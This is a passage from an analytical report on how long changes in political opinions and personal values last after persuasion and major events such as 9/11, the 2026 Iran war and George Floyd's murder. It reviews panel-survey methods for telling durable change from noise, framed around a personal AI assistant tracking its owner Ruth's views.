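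Some people do form lasting judgments from what they read. In an experiment by Chong and Druckman on urban growth, the effect of strong arguments had mostly faded after 21 days, except among the few participants most inclined to think hard. In the 2000 campaign, ads had large but brief effects on the least educated voters, smaller but longer-lasting effects on those with a middling education, and little effect on the most educated.

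Prompting people to reflect might help an effect last. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people more intellectually humble, and the full gain remained after 14 days. But intellectual humility may fade differently from opinions on policy.

### Repetition and competing messages

After a terrorist attack, Ruth will see dozens of stories about it. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* tested repetition with 2,588 people, who answered five surveys about climate change. Some received one persuasive message and others received three, spaced either two days or a week apart. Three messages did not persuade people more than one did, but the effect faded more slowly. A week later, 83% of it remained, compared with 32% after a single message. By eight weeks this difference had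 disappeared, and only 6% to 8% of people in either group were still persuaded.

A study of repeated news framing, described in the online magazine Communication Currents, found a longer-lasting effect. A single article still had an effect after two weeks but not after six. People who read several articles over the first two weeks still showed an effect at six weeks. Repetition worked best on people with a moderate knowledge of politics.

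Hill and colleagues point out that a short-term effect can also become a long-term one if the messages keep coming. If Ruth's assistant has been picking more stories about threats for her, the fact that she still holds the view in the spring is weaker evidence that she would hold it without those stories.

Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, studied regular Fox News viewers who watched CNN instead. According to EGAP's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, they paid the viewers only if they passed quizzes about the programmes, and surveyed them three days after the payments ended and again several months later. The viewers became 7 points more likely to support voting by mail, Yale Alumni Magazine's *changing the channel* reports. Most later went back to Fox, and many of the effects seem to have disappeared, though the later data are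 inconclusive.

*Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022) separates the effects of time and opposing messages. The experiment randomly assigned what participants read about climate change and surveyed them four times, with 2,898 people in the last survey. News about the science made their beliefs more accurate and raised support for government action, including among Republicans. Both gains faded with time. Opinion pieces that cast doubt on the science also reduced them, but stories about conflict between the parties did not.

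### When facts outlast opinions

People sometimes remember a fact after it has stopped affecting their opinion. *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves* (2021) reports an experiment that showed 31,404 voters three weeks of television ads from interest groups, about either immigration or discrimination against transgender people. Researchers surveyed the voters while the ads were running, one day after they stopped, or three days after. Three of the four ads barely changed opinions, and the effect of the fourth faded within a day, yet voters remembered a fact from one of the ads.

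That result covers only one fact over a few days, and the climate experiment shows that accurate beliefs fade too. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* followed people for six months after they received information about it. By the end, most of the effects on their beliefs were too small to distinguish from chance. Lodge even found the opposite pattern, since his readers kept their judgments after forgetting the facts behind them.

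Ruth's memory of the news is therefore a poor guide to her current opinion. In six months, she may still remember that the attackers met in places without cameras but have gone back to opposing more cameras. Or she may have forgotten that detail and still support wider surveillance.

### Do central attitudes resist persuasion?

Many political scientists think that central attitudes, those linked to many of a person's other opinions, are harder to change than peripheral ones. Ruth's opposition to surveillance may be central, since she has donated to the cause for years. If central attitudes really did resist persuasion, her remark after the attack would suggest an unusually deep change.

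*Central Attitudes in Political Belief Systems are More Resistant to Change*, a conference paper from April 2026, tested the common view with simulations, panel surveys and experiments. It found that central attitudes were more stable over time, but people who held them were no harder to persuade when somebody tried. One possible explanation is that persuasion moves these attitudes and the person's other opinions later pull them back.

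There is also some evidence that people resist changing their political beliefs. In *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, 40 people read challenges to their beliefs while in a brain scanner. On average, the strength of their political beliefs fell by 0.31 points and that of their non-political beliefs by 1.28. About seven weeks later, the political beliefs were still 0.20 points below their starting level and the non-political ones 0.75 points below. Although the political beliefs changed much less, a similar share of the change lasted, 65% for political beliefs and 59% for non-political ones. Only 34 people answered the later questions, so the small difference between those shares means little.

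The libertarian opinion pieces persuaded even Democrats, moving them by 0.58 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.88 for Republicans. Journalists, congressional staff and other policy professionals, who presumably had firmer views than most people, also changed their answers, though less than the Mechanical Turk workers did.

Ruth's long commitment therefore doesn't prove that her new view is deeply held. If anything, the stability of central attitudes is a reason to expect her to return to her old view.

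### Retention rates compared

The table lists the main results by how long after the message the later survey took place. Some percentages are calculated from the effects the researchers reported.

| Study | What people saw or heard | Delay | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *“Outside Lobbying” over the Airwaves* | Interest-group ads on television | 1 day | About none, for the one ad that had an effect |
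| Hill and colleagues | Ads for governor, Senate and House | 1–2 days | 50% |
| Tappin and Hewitt | Positions of Trump and Obama | 3 days | About 50% |
| Hill and colleagues | Presidential ads | About 4 days | 50% |
| Gerber and colleagues | Ads for the governor of Texas | 1 week | About none |
| Baum and colleagues | Clip from Fox News or MSNBC | 1 week | 37% (Fox), 47% (MSNBC) |
| *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* | One or three climate messages | 1 week | 32% (one), 83% (three) |
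| Coppock | Messages in 18 experiments | 10 days | 44% on average |
| Coppock and colleagues | Newspaper opinion pieces | 10 and 30 days | 52%, then 50% |
| Communication Currents | One news article | 6 weeks | None |
| *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence* | Challenges to beliefs | About 7 weeks | 65% (political), 59% (other) |
| *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* | One or three climate messages | 8 weeks | 6–8% of people still persuaded |
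| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Conversation with an AI | 5–10 months | 14% |

No single half-life fits these results. After about a week, between 0% and 83% of an effect remained, depending on the message and how often people saw it. Half of the opinion pieces' effect disappeared in ten days, but the rest remained at thirty, so their effect had no constant half-life. An assistant that assumed a ten-day half-life for every issue would be wrong about most of them, so such figures are a limited guide to how long it should wait before an update. These studies also all concern messages from researchers or campaigns, and a real attack may affect people differently.

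As with the Danish voters, an average doesn't show what happened to any one person. If half of an effect remains after ten days, everyone may have kept half of their change, or half of the people may have kept all of theirs and the rest none. Coppock gives an example in which a message affects half of the people only at first and the other half only later. The average effect stays the same, although nobody's change of opinion lasted from the first survey to the second.

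## Which major events leave a lasting change?

Everyone in Ruth's country heard about the attack within hours, so researchers have no comparison group like the ones in the persuasion experiments. They have to estimate what people would have said if the attack had not happened.

How much of a change lasts varies a lot by event. Americans' trust in their government rose after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but most of that rise had disappeared a year later. By contrast, seven months after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020, white Democrats still saw more discrimination against Black Americans than they had before the murder.

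### Measuring the effect of an event

Comparing polls from before and after an event can misstate its effect, because opinion may already have been moving. Suppose support for wider surveillance was 40%, 41% and 42% in the three months before an attack and 50% in the month after. The last figure is 9 points above the earlier average. But support was rising by a point a month and would probably have reached 43% without the attack, so the attack added about 7 points.

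An interrupted time series deals with this by using many surveys before and after the event. Researchers estimate the level and trend of opinion beforehand and check whether either changed afterwards. They can follow an effect for months this way, but the results also include the effects of anything else that happens in those months, such as an election campaign.

A regression discontinuity in time looks for a sudden jump between answers given just before an event and those given just after. Other influences on opinion rarely change so abruptly, so a jump is good evidence that the event caused it. The method can miss a slow change, though, and it can't separate the event's effect from the effects of immediate reactions, such as protests or a president's speech.

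Both methods usually survey different people each time, so they don't show who changed. A recontacted panel does, because researchers interview the same people shortly before the event and again afterward. But some people don't answer the second time, and the comparison only works if the question stays the same.

### The rally after September 11

A rally effect is a rise in a leader's support during a crisis. The largest recorded by the polling company Gallup followed the September 11 attacks. President George W. Bush's job approval among Americans rose from 51% in Gallup's last survey before the attacks to 90% by September 21–22. *Rally Effect of 9/11 Terrorist Attacks Virtually Gone* (Moore, 2002) compared this and other measures with Gallup's figures from a year later.

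| Measure | Before the attacks | Highest level after | September 2002 | Share of the rise that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of Bush | 51% | 90% | 66% | 38% |
| Approval of Congress | 42% | 84% | 52% | 24% |
| Trust in government on international problems | 68% | 83% | 71% | 20% |
| Trust in government on domestic problems | 60% | 77% | 63% | 18% |

The figure for Congress is uncertain because another Gallup poll a week earlier put its approval at 46%, which would mean that only about a tenth of the rise remained.

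Bush's approval rating stayed within five points of its peak for 16 weeks, whereas earlier presidents had typically lost that much within one to four weeks after rallies, according to Gallup's *Bush Approval Ratings One Year After the Peak* (2002). Over the year, his rating fell about six points every three months. At that pace, half of the 39-point rise took about ten months to disappear, far longer than the few days or weeks in most of the persuasion experiments.

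Some of that decline was probably a response to new events. In early January 2002, two thirds of Americans thought the United States and its allies were winning the war on terrorism. By September only a little more than a third did. Moore suggests that approval of the war in Afghanistan may have raised people's general satisfaction with the country, which fell over the same period. If so, part of the apparent fading of September 11's effect was disappointment with later events.

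The size of a rally in approval also depends on the dates chosen. According to Gallup, George H. W. Bush's approval rating rose by 18 points when the Gulf War began in January 1991, but by 31 points from early January to its peak of 89%. A year after the victory it was 41%, well below the 58% where it had started.

Most Americans whose trust in government rose in the autumn of 2001 had probably lost that new trust within a year, so a personal AI would have been wrong to record it as a lasting change. At the time, some observers thought, with record poll figures to support them, that Americans might be returning for good to the high levels of trust they had shown before the Vietnam War and Watergate.

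### No majority rally for the Iran war

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, Americans did not rally in the same way. Ramsay and Gallagher (2026) reviewed the published polls from the war's first two months in *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*. Support for the war peaked at 45% to 50% as the attacks began and was mostly in the thirties after the first week. President Trump's average approval rating was 41% just before the war and 39% when a ceasefire was announced on April 7. Ramsay and Gallagher warn that the war's effect on that rating can't be neatly isolated, because his tariffs and the violence of his immigration enforcement were also unpopular.

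Americans have rallied behind wars that their own government started, as they did in January 1991, so the fact that the US started this one can't be the whole explanation. In 2026 the government had done little to prepare the public. In a Quinnipiac poll from early March, 62% said the administration had not clearly explained its reasons for the attack.

CBS News and YouGov, like Rune Slothuus in Denmark, were lucky with their timing. They finished a survey of 2,264 adults on February 27, the day before the attack, and interviewed 1,399 of the same people again on March 2 and 3. According to FiftyPlusOne's *What divides MAGA and non-MAGA Republicans on foreign policy?* (2026), 51% favoured military action before the attack and 44% approved of it afterwards, which looks like a drop in support rather than a rally.

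However, the first survey asked about military action "to try to prevent them from producing nuclear weapons", while the second asked only about military action against Iran. A person could say yes to the first and no to the second without changing her mind. CBS News' *Most say Trump administration still hasn't explained Iran goals* (2026) notes the difference in wording. It also reports that the people who moved to disapproval thought the administration had not explained its goals, and that they expected a long war or didn't know how long it would last. This is consistent with a real change of mind, but also with an effect of the wording, since only the first question stated a goal.

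The first survey may also have been taken when support was unusually high. CBS News reported at the time that approval of military action to stop Iran from making nuclear weapons had risen in the days before the attack, after Trump's State of the Union address on February 24. If the speech raised support only briefly, some of the later drop could be that effect fading.

Among Republicans, support was 84% before the attack and 85% after it. If the vaguer question in the second survey lowered support among Republicans too, the attack could have raised their support slightly without these figures showing it. CBS and YouGov could have found out by asking both questions in the second survey. Similarly, Ruth's assistant will learn little about whether her views have changed if it asks her about "police cameras" in March and "mass surveillance" in June.

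Opinion on the war kept changing long after the first week. CFR's *What Do Voters Think of Operation Epic Fury After Three Months?* (2026) reports that, in an average of national polls, opposition rose from 47.3% at the start to 58% three months later, while support barely changed, from 35.1% to 35.7%. Judging by these totals, most of the new opponents had not taken a side at first.

The largest shift came late, among Republicans who don't identify with Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement, and it isn't visible in national totals. YouGov found that in April, more of this group called the war the right decision than the wrong one, by 18 points. By July, more called it the wrong decision, by 20 points. Among MAGA Republicans, the margin in favour barely changed, from 75 points to 72. As with the Venezuela polls, some of the shift could come from people changing what they call themselves.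 Still, an assistant that watched a non-MAGA Republican only during the first few weeks could easily have concluded that the war had not changed her opinion.

By November, 71% of Americans wanted Congress to pass a law ending the war with Iran, according to *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war* (Lange, 2026). New facts could explain this without any change in values: Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, petrol prices had risen and the war had dragged on.

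### The murder of George Floyd

On May 25, 2020, the police officer Derek Chauvin murdered George Floyd, a Black man, in Minneapolis. Video of the killing spread quickly, and protests followed across the United States.

Reny and Newman (2021), in *The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence*, used a large set of weekly surveys to look for a sudden change in opinion around the killing of George Floyd in May 2020. They found that views of the police quickly became less favourable and that more people saw discrimination against Black Americans, mainly among liberals and those with little racial prejudice. Conservatives and highly prejudiced people changed slightly and briefly, or not at all. Because the protests started so soon after the killing, these results reflect the combined effect of the two.

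A later study in the journal *Political Science Research and Methods* followed opinion for longer and measured it in several ways. Its first measure was a question Gallup asks most months, in which people name the most important problems facing the country. The share who named racism or race relations rose from 3.6% in the first half of May 2020 to 16.5% in June. The increase was 21 points among Black respondents, 14 among white Democrats and 6 among white Republicans.

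Television news coverage faded fairly fast. In the month before the murder, Fox News mentioned Black Americans about 4 times a day and MSNBC about 5 times. In the month after, the averages were 24 and 20, and by September they were down to 11 and 8. The coverage also differed between channels. From June to October, nearly half of the Fox News episodes that mentioned Black Americans mentioned them alongside words such as "violence" or "riot", about twice the share on MSNBC.

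The share of people who named race as a top problem also fell after June, but it had not returned to its old level by May 2021, when the data end. Concern lasted most clearly among white Democrats. It seems to have lasted among Black respondents as well, though Gallup interviewed too few of them each month for a firm test. White Republicans showed weaker signs of a lasting change.

Which problem people name depends partly on what has their attention at the time. The share who named the pandemic fell from 38.2% to 18.2% between the same two surveys, but presumably few of those people had stopped caring about it. The later study therefore also used Nationscape, the large weekly survey that Reny and Newman had analyzed, to see how people felt about white and Black Americans as groups.

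After George Floyd's murder in 2020, white Democrats became more favourable to Black people relative to white people, while white Republicans became less so. Both shifts lasted through the rest of the year. Every group perceived more discrimination against Black Americans just after the murder, but this lasted only among white Democrats. Scores on racial resentment, another standard measure of racial attitudes, fell at first. They quickly returned to their earlier level among white Republicans and had done so among Black respondents by the end of the year, but they stayed lower among white Democrats.

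White Democrats showed lasting changes on nearly every measure, white Republicans mostly returned to their earlier views or moved in the opposite direction, and Black respondents' changes lasted on some questions but not others.

In a test of automatic associations, people sort faces and words as fast as they can. Those who are quicker when Black faces share a key with negative words get a higher bias score. Among volunteers who took the test online, average bias fell by 0.07 standard deviations between the week before the murder and the week after, then rose part of the way back. White conservatives' scores fell slightly more than white liberals' did, even though white Republicans' stated views were moving in the other direction. These volunteers may not resemble other conservatives, but the result suggests that two measures of what sounds like the same attitude can change in opposite ways.

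### Why two studies of the same survey disagreed

Reny and Newman found no change in racial prejudice in the Nationscape data, but the later study found one. The later study suggests that the difference comes from the method. Reny and Newman used a regression discontinuity and data up to early September, while the later study used an interrupted time series covering all of 2020.

Both could be right. Suppose opinion doesn't change on the day of an event but then drifts by one point a month for six months. Testing for a jump on that day would show no change, but comparing the average before the event with the average after it would show a change of 3.5 points.

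The second result, that feelings about racial groups changed for months, is more relevant to a personal AI, which has to predict its owner's values six months ahead. But it is weaker evidence about the cause. The second half of 2020 also brought a presidential election campaign in which the candidates argued about policing and race, and an interrupted time series can't easily separate a slow effect of the murder from an effect of the campaign. The early jump in views of the police is therefore the firmest evidence that the killing and the protests changed opinion.

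### Evidence on values

Approval of a president and concern about racism are opinions in the sense used here. Fewer studies have measured values before and after a major event. Most of them use psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts values into four broad groups. Conservation covers security, tradition and conformity, and its opposite, openness to change, covers independence and new experience. Self-transcendence covers care for other people and for nature, and its opposite, self-enhancement, covers ambition and power.

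The study closest to Ruth's situation is about the bombings of July 7, 2005, which killed 52 people on London's public transport. *Boosting Belligerence* (Van de Vyver, Houston and colleagues, 2016) compared two representative samples of the British public, 2,031 people in all, one interviewed about six weeks before the attack and the other one month after it. Among people on the left, agreement with "I feel loyal to Britain despite any faults it may have" was 0.21 points higher after the bombings on a five-point scale, and agreement that there should be equality for all groups in Britain was 0.19 points lower. Answers on the right were much the same as before, so the gap between left and right on both questions disappeared. Prejudice against Muslims and immigrants also rose on the left.

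These changes are modest. A shift of 0.2 points could mean that one person in five moved by one step. The researchers also measured agreement with rules and concern for the weak, and detected no change in either. Van de Vyver and colleagues used a single question for each value and say that their measures were not perfect. More importantly for this report, they did not run a third survey, so nobody knows whether people on the left still felt this way a year later.

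*Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* summarizes research which found that Finnish adolescents placed more importance on security after September 11, but that its importance to them soon returned to its earlier level. The attacks had frightened them without changing much in their daily lives.

Wars closer to home may have longer effects. *Value changes during war* surveyed 600 Jewish Israelis aged 18 to 35 several weeks before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and again eight months later. By the second survey, they cared more about the security of society and power over others, and less about achievement and freedom of action. The war was still going on then, so the study shows that values can stay different for eight months under continuing threat, but not that the change outlasts the threat. *Brief report*, an earlier and much smaller study by Daniel, Fortuna and colleagues,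 followed 39 Israeli adolescents whose town came under bombardment in 2006 and found that tradition, power and security became more important to them.

The pandemic produced the best data, because a research team in Australia had been measuring the same people's values since 2017. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2022) found in *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* that values had been stable for the three years before it. In April 2020, conservation values became more important and openness to change less so. The researchers explain in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that conservation values were still above their old level at the end of the year. Independence and intellectual interests had recovered by then, but pleasure and enjoyment had not. Care for others and for nature held steady in April but later declined, especially among people who worried about their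 health.

Results from other countries were less consistent. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* (Vecchione, 2022) describes a Polish study in which security and caring for others became more important two weeks into the first lockdown, but most of that increase had disappeared two weeks later. Humility and tolerance also became more important, and those increases lasted for at least those two weeks.

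Vecchione's own study followed 187 Italians from July 2020, when the virus seemed to be retreating, to the peak of the second wave in November. On average, none of the four groups of values changed, but individuals' values did, in different directions. People whose finances had got worse were more likely to put more weight on conservation. This may be the most useful of these results for a personal AI, since it suggests that an event's effect on the owner's life can matter more than the event itself.

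These studies show that values can shift within days of a shock, usually toward security. This weakens the rule that opinions change easily but values don't. Even if Ruth's assistant found that she now put more weight on safety in general, and not just in her views on cameras, it couldn't assume the change would last.

### Could anyone have known at the time?

The size of the first reaction is a poor guide to how long it will last. Approval of Congress doubled after September 11 but lost most of the gain within a year. Non-MAGA Republicans turned against the Iran war after showing little early sign that they would.

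Whether the circumstances continue seems to matter more. The young Israelis were still at war, and the Australians were still living with the pandemic at the end of 2020, but the Finnish teenagers went back to an ordinary school year. If the attack in Ruth's city turns out to be the first of several, her concern for safety is more likely to last than if nothing more happens. But no one can know two days after the first attack whether more will follow.

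The other useful clue, available in advance, is how well the change fits what a person already believed. After Floyd's murder, the changes lasted longest among white Democrats, who were already more sympathetic to the protesters' case. A study of Israeli opinion on deals to free hostages held by Hamas found a similar pattern. It covered more than 7,000 people in five samples between late 2023 and early 2025, according to AlphaGalileo's *Values, Not Just Politics, Shape Israeli Opinions on Hostage Deals, Study Finds*. *The role of personal values in opinion formation* found that the values people reported before the first deal predicted their opinions a year later, and that opinions were more stable when they fitted a person's values.

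Ruth's new support for surveillance looks fragile by this standard too. The London study is the main reason for caution, because the people who moved most were on the left, and they moved away from their earlier views. That mismatch would suggest they drifted back within months, but they may not have.

Researchers also identified these patterns afterwards, from a handful of very large events. Nobody has shown that the patterns can be used to predict which future events will leave a lasting change. So in the first week, Ruth's assistant can learn more from its old records of her than from the scale of the attack or the national polls, but only her later answers can show whether her new view lasts.

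## Can lasting change be told from noise in one person?

Zaller and Feldman point out that nobody can tell a real change of attitude from random fluctuation with answers from only two points in time. Two sociologists have built a test that uses a third answer.

### Two models of a changing answer

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, start from two accounts of what happens when someone answers the same question year after year. One is active updating, in which a change persists and becomes the new starting point:

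*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the person's answer at time *t*, and *v*ₜ is whatever has pushed it up or down since the previous answer. Each answer starts from the previous one, so it still contains every earlier push.

In the other account the person has a settled disposition, a stable baseline to which her answers return:

*y*ₜ = *U* + *v*ₜ

The baseline *U* stays the same throughout the study. A push affects one answer and has no effect on the next.

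Suppose Ruth usually answers 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly against wider surveillance) to 5 (strongly in favour), and the attack raises her answer by two points. If nothing else happens, active updating gives the answers 2, 4, 4, 4 and a settled disposition gives 2, 4, 2, 2. The first two answers are the same in both cases.

Neither model implies much about how she thinks. A person can update without reflection, by drifting along with her friends. A settled disposition doesn't have to be a firm conviction either, since someone who answers almost at random also fits the second model if her answers scatter around the same point.

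### What a third answer adds

If people actively update, their second answer is the best guide to their third, and the first adds nothing. If they have settled dispositions, the first and second answers are equally good guides, because each is the baseline plus a temporary push. Kiley and Vaisey put both possibilities into one equation:

expected *y*₃ = α + φβ*y*₂ + (1 − φ)β*y*₁

φ is the share of the weight on the second answer. A φ near 0.5 suggests a fixed baseline, and a φ near 1 suggests that changes persist. β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and is 0 if people answer at random. α is a constant, the same for everyone.

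Maya and Owen are two invented respondents who both answer 2 in the first survey and 4 in the second. If, for simplicity, α is 0 and β is 1, the prediction for the third survey is 4φ + 2(1 − φ), which is 4 under active updating and 3 under settled dispositions. In the third survey, Maya answers 4 again and Owen goes back to 2.

Maya's and Owen's third answers average 3, exactly what a φ of 0.5 predicts, so together they are no evidence of updating. Maya seems to have changed her mind, but her baseline may have been 3 all along, with one answer that happened to fall a point below it and two a point above. φ rises above 0.5 only if people like Maya outnumber people like Owen. With three Mayas for every Owen, the average third answer is 3.5 and φ is 0.75. Even then, the test can't show which of the Mayas really changed, because it only measures the group.

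### Results from the General Social Survey

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. They used three panels from between 2006 and 2014, each interviewed three times, about two years apart. Most values of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. They found no evidence of active updating for 75 of the questions, about 40%.

One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Its φ was 0.62, higher than for three quarters of the questions. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all 257 had settled dispositions, about half should have returned to their first answer by the third survey, since the unusual answer was as likely to be their second as their first. But 147 kept their new answer, 18 more than expected. Kiley and Vaisey conclude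 that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed evidence of persistent change.

The true number is probably about twice as high. If 37 people had changed for good and the other 220 had split evenly, 37 + 110 = 147 would have kept their new answer. Those 37 people are still less than 2% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey estimated persistent change at below 1% for most questions and at most 5% for any, and these figures may be too low for the same reason.

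Changes in behaviour lasted better than changes in private attitudes. People who started going to church or a bar tended to continue, presumably because they made friends there. If Ruth joined a campaign for more cameras, that would be better evidence of a lasting change than her remark.

The question about confidence in the people running the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ. Its φ was 0.95 in the panel interviewed in 2008, 2010 and 2012, but Barack Obama had replaced George W. Bush between the first two surveys. It was 0.57 in the next panel, when Obama was in office throughout. A Democrat could distrust Bush's officials and then trust Obama's for years without any change in what she wants from a government.

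All six questions about gay rights also showed evidence of updating, in years when Obama and other leaders endorsed same-sex marriage. Support for legalizing marijuana rose considerably too, but the evidence that individuals had updated was weak. Kiley and Vaisey think the rise came mostly from younger generations replacing older ones. A national trend can therefore be large and lasting even if few individuals have changed their minds, which is another reason for an assistant not to infer its owner's views from polls.

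### A second method and its limits

In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) fitted several versions of both models to all three answers instead of predicting only the third. They analysed the three panels separately, which gave 536 combinations of a question and a panel. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of them and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Updating fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which were about whether people read a newspaper, go to bars or have a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, because a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it.

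The 16% is a share of question-panel combinations, not of people. Vaisey and Kiley say that neither of their methods can show how many people made a lasting change. A small minority can cause a question to count as showing active updating, and a few people may have made a lasting change on a question that counts as settled.

They also write that the circumstances behind lasting change are rare and "seem confined to major public events". The general result gives Ruth's assistant good reason to expect her to return to her old view, but a terrorist attack in a city she knows may be one of those events. Since much of the change after September 11 and other major events faded, the assistant should still expect her to return to her old view, but with less confidence.

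The three-wave test is also badly suited to an event that shifts everyone's answers. If an attack permanently raised every person's answer by one point, the constant α would absorb the rise and φ would not change. The follow-up method allows for a shift in the average, and it fitted most questions well enough without one. But the United States had no attack on the scale of September 11 in those years.

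When surveys are two years apart, a view that someone holds for eighteen months and then drops can look like noise. In that time, Ruth's assistant would have sent eighteen monthly donations. Kiley and Vaisey note that short-term changes in attitude may matter for short-term behaviour.

### Noise from the questions

Some of the inconsistency may come from the surveys rather than the respondents. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the interviews from which Converse had concluded that much of the public has no real opinions. Achen estimated how much random error the vague questions and answer categories had added, and found that it explained nearly all the inconsistency. He also noted that Converse had to revise his questions for members of Congress because their simplistic wording made them hard to answer.

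The teacher who wanted more spending in May and cuts in June shows that vague questions can't be the whole explanation. But vague questions do add random error, which pulls φ toward 0.5, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge. For example, suppose everyone's true view shifts permanently between surveys. If the variance of these shifts is a fifth of the starting variance in people's views, and the question adds random error with a variance half the starting variance, φ comes out at about 0.62, the same as for the abortion question. A φ in that range could therefore mean that a few people changed a lot or that everyone changed a little.

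An assistant can reduce this kind of error by asking about an issue in more than one way. When Kiley and Vaisey combined related questions into one scale, people's answers became more consistent, while the estimated amount of active updating stayed about the same. Ruth's average answer on station cameras, phone records and face recognition would be a steadier measure than her answer on any one of them, and it should still show any lasting change.

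### Longer panels

Researchers who follow people for longer find more lasting change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, analysed 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits from six long-running panels in five countries. He found strong evidence that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life, although these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. Answers also fluctuated considerably from year to year. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two long German panels and also found that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than before.

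The two sides disagree less than it seems. According to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, earlier researchers had asked whether people change, not how much. Across 609 questions from seven surveys, the paper found that change within a person was common but generally small, which fits the imaginary population in which everyone shifts a little. An assistant should therefore expect Ruth's views to drift over the years, and a profile that never changed would slowly go out of date, but a sudden reversal that lasts is much less common.

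The assistant also can't easily predict the drift from events in Ruth's life. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) used four long panels from Germany, Switzerland and the UK to study marriage, the birth of a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. It found that none of these had a substantive effect on people's political views. This evidence is much broader than Vecchione's small Italian study, which linked money troubles to a shift in values. Basic values may respond to such events more than political opinions do, but if Ruth loses her job, her assistant shouldn't assume that her politics have changed.

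### The chance that one person has changed

Kiley (2021), in *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, came closer to a result about individuals by dividing people into three groups. Opinion holders stay on one side of an issue. Vacillating changers make up a new answer each time, more or less at random. Durable changers switch once and stay there. Since the same three answers can often come from more than one group, Kiley used a statistical model to estimate the size of each group.

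An estimated 51% of people were opinion holders on whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry, 44% were vacillating and 5% had changed durably. Across 544 questions from ten sets of panel data, durable changers made up less than 5% of people on about half the questions and more than 10% on only 17% of the questions. Durable change exceeded its expected level most on a question about Richard Nixon, in a panel that ran from 1972 to 1976 and so covered the Watergate scandal.

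Kiley's average estimates for the marriage question can be used to calculate the odds that one person's change is durable. Suppose someone opposed same-sex marriage in the first survey and supported it in the second. The chance that she has durably changed is only about 14%, because people who vacillate are much more common than people who durably change. If she supports it again in the third survey, the chance rises to 34%. If the same estimates held for later surveys, a fourth survey in which she supported it would raise the chance to 61%, and a fifth to 83%.

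How strongly she answers matters even more. Durable changers chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" 68% of the time when they gave an opinion, compared with 25% for vacillating people. The chance that she has changed for good is about 91% if all three of her answers are strong and about 4% if none are.

These numbers apply to a single issue during a period when party leaders were changing sides, and real people don't fall neatly into three groups. A strong answer in a routine survey is also probably better evidence than one given two days after an attack. But the calculation shows why an assistant should record how firmly Ruth stated her view as well as which side she took.

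It also treats each answer as independent of the last, which is more reasonable for surveys two years apart than for conversations on consecutive days. Nepaul and Stern (2026), in *A Dynamic Discrete Choice Approach to Attitude Stability and Constraint*, used interviews with 86,816 people in the UK between 2014 and 2019 to estimate how fast people return to their usual level after an unexplained departure. Half of the departure disappeared in about ten days for trust in members of parliament, and in about a month for the feeling that politicians respond to people like oneself. If Ruth repeats her view three times in one week, the assistant has learned little more than if she had said it once.

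These half-lives exclude swings shared by the whole public, such as those around the Brexit referendum, which Nepaul and Stern estimated separately. The effect of a terrorist attack would partly be a shared swing, and it could last longer.

The assistant also can't assume that Ruth is steady on surveillance because she is steady on something else. Kiley compared 166 questions from the General Social Survey and found that people who gave stable answers to one were hardly more likely to give stable answers to another, with an average correlation of 0.04. Closely related questions were an exception, and those on civil liberties formed one of the clearest clusters. The assistant would therefore learn more about how stable Ruth's view on cameras is from years of consistent views on free speech than on farm subsidies.

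People's answers were also steadier on specific policies than on general questions about morality or ideology. Ruth may answer more reliably about station cameras than about whether she values security above liberty, though a value profile is meant to hold the second kind of answer.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

People change a noticeable share of their moral judgments within days, even without news. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each description covered eight features, such as the number of children who depended on the patient, the years of life a transplant would add and the number of violent crimes the patient had committed. Each session contained 60 choices, and six of them appeared twice in every session. The researchers reshuffled the order of the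 patients and features each time so that people would not recognise a repeated choice.

The study offered five sessions with up to three days between them. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only them. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated choice about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly balanced.

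Keswani and colleagues also tested whether people's way of choosing had changed. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session and checked how often the models for different sessions agreed. Agreement tended to be lower when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

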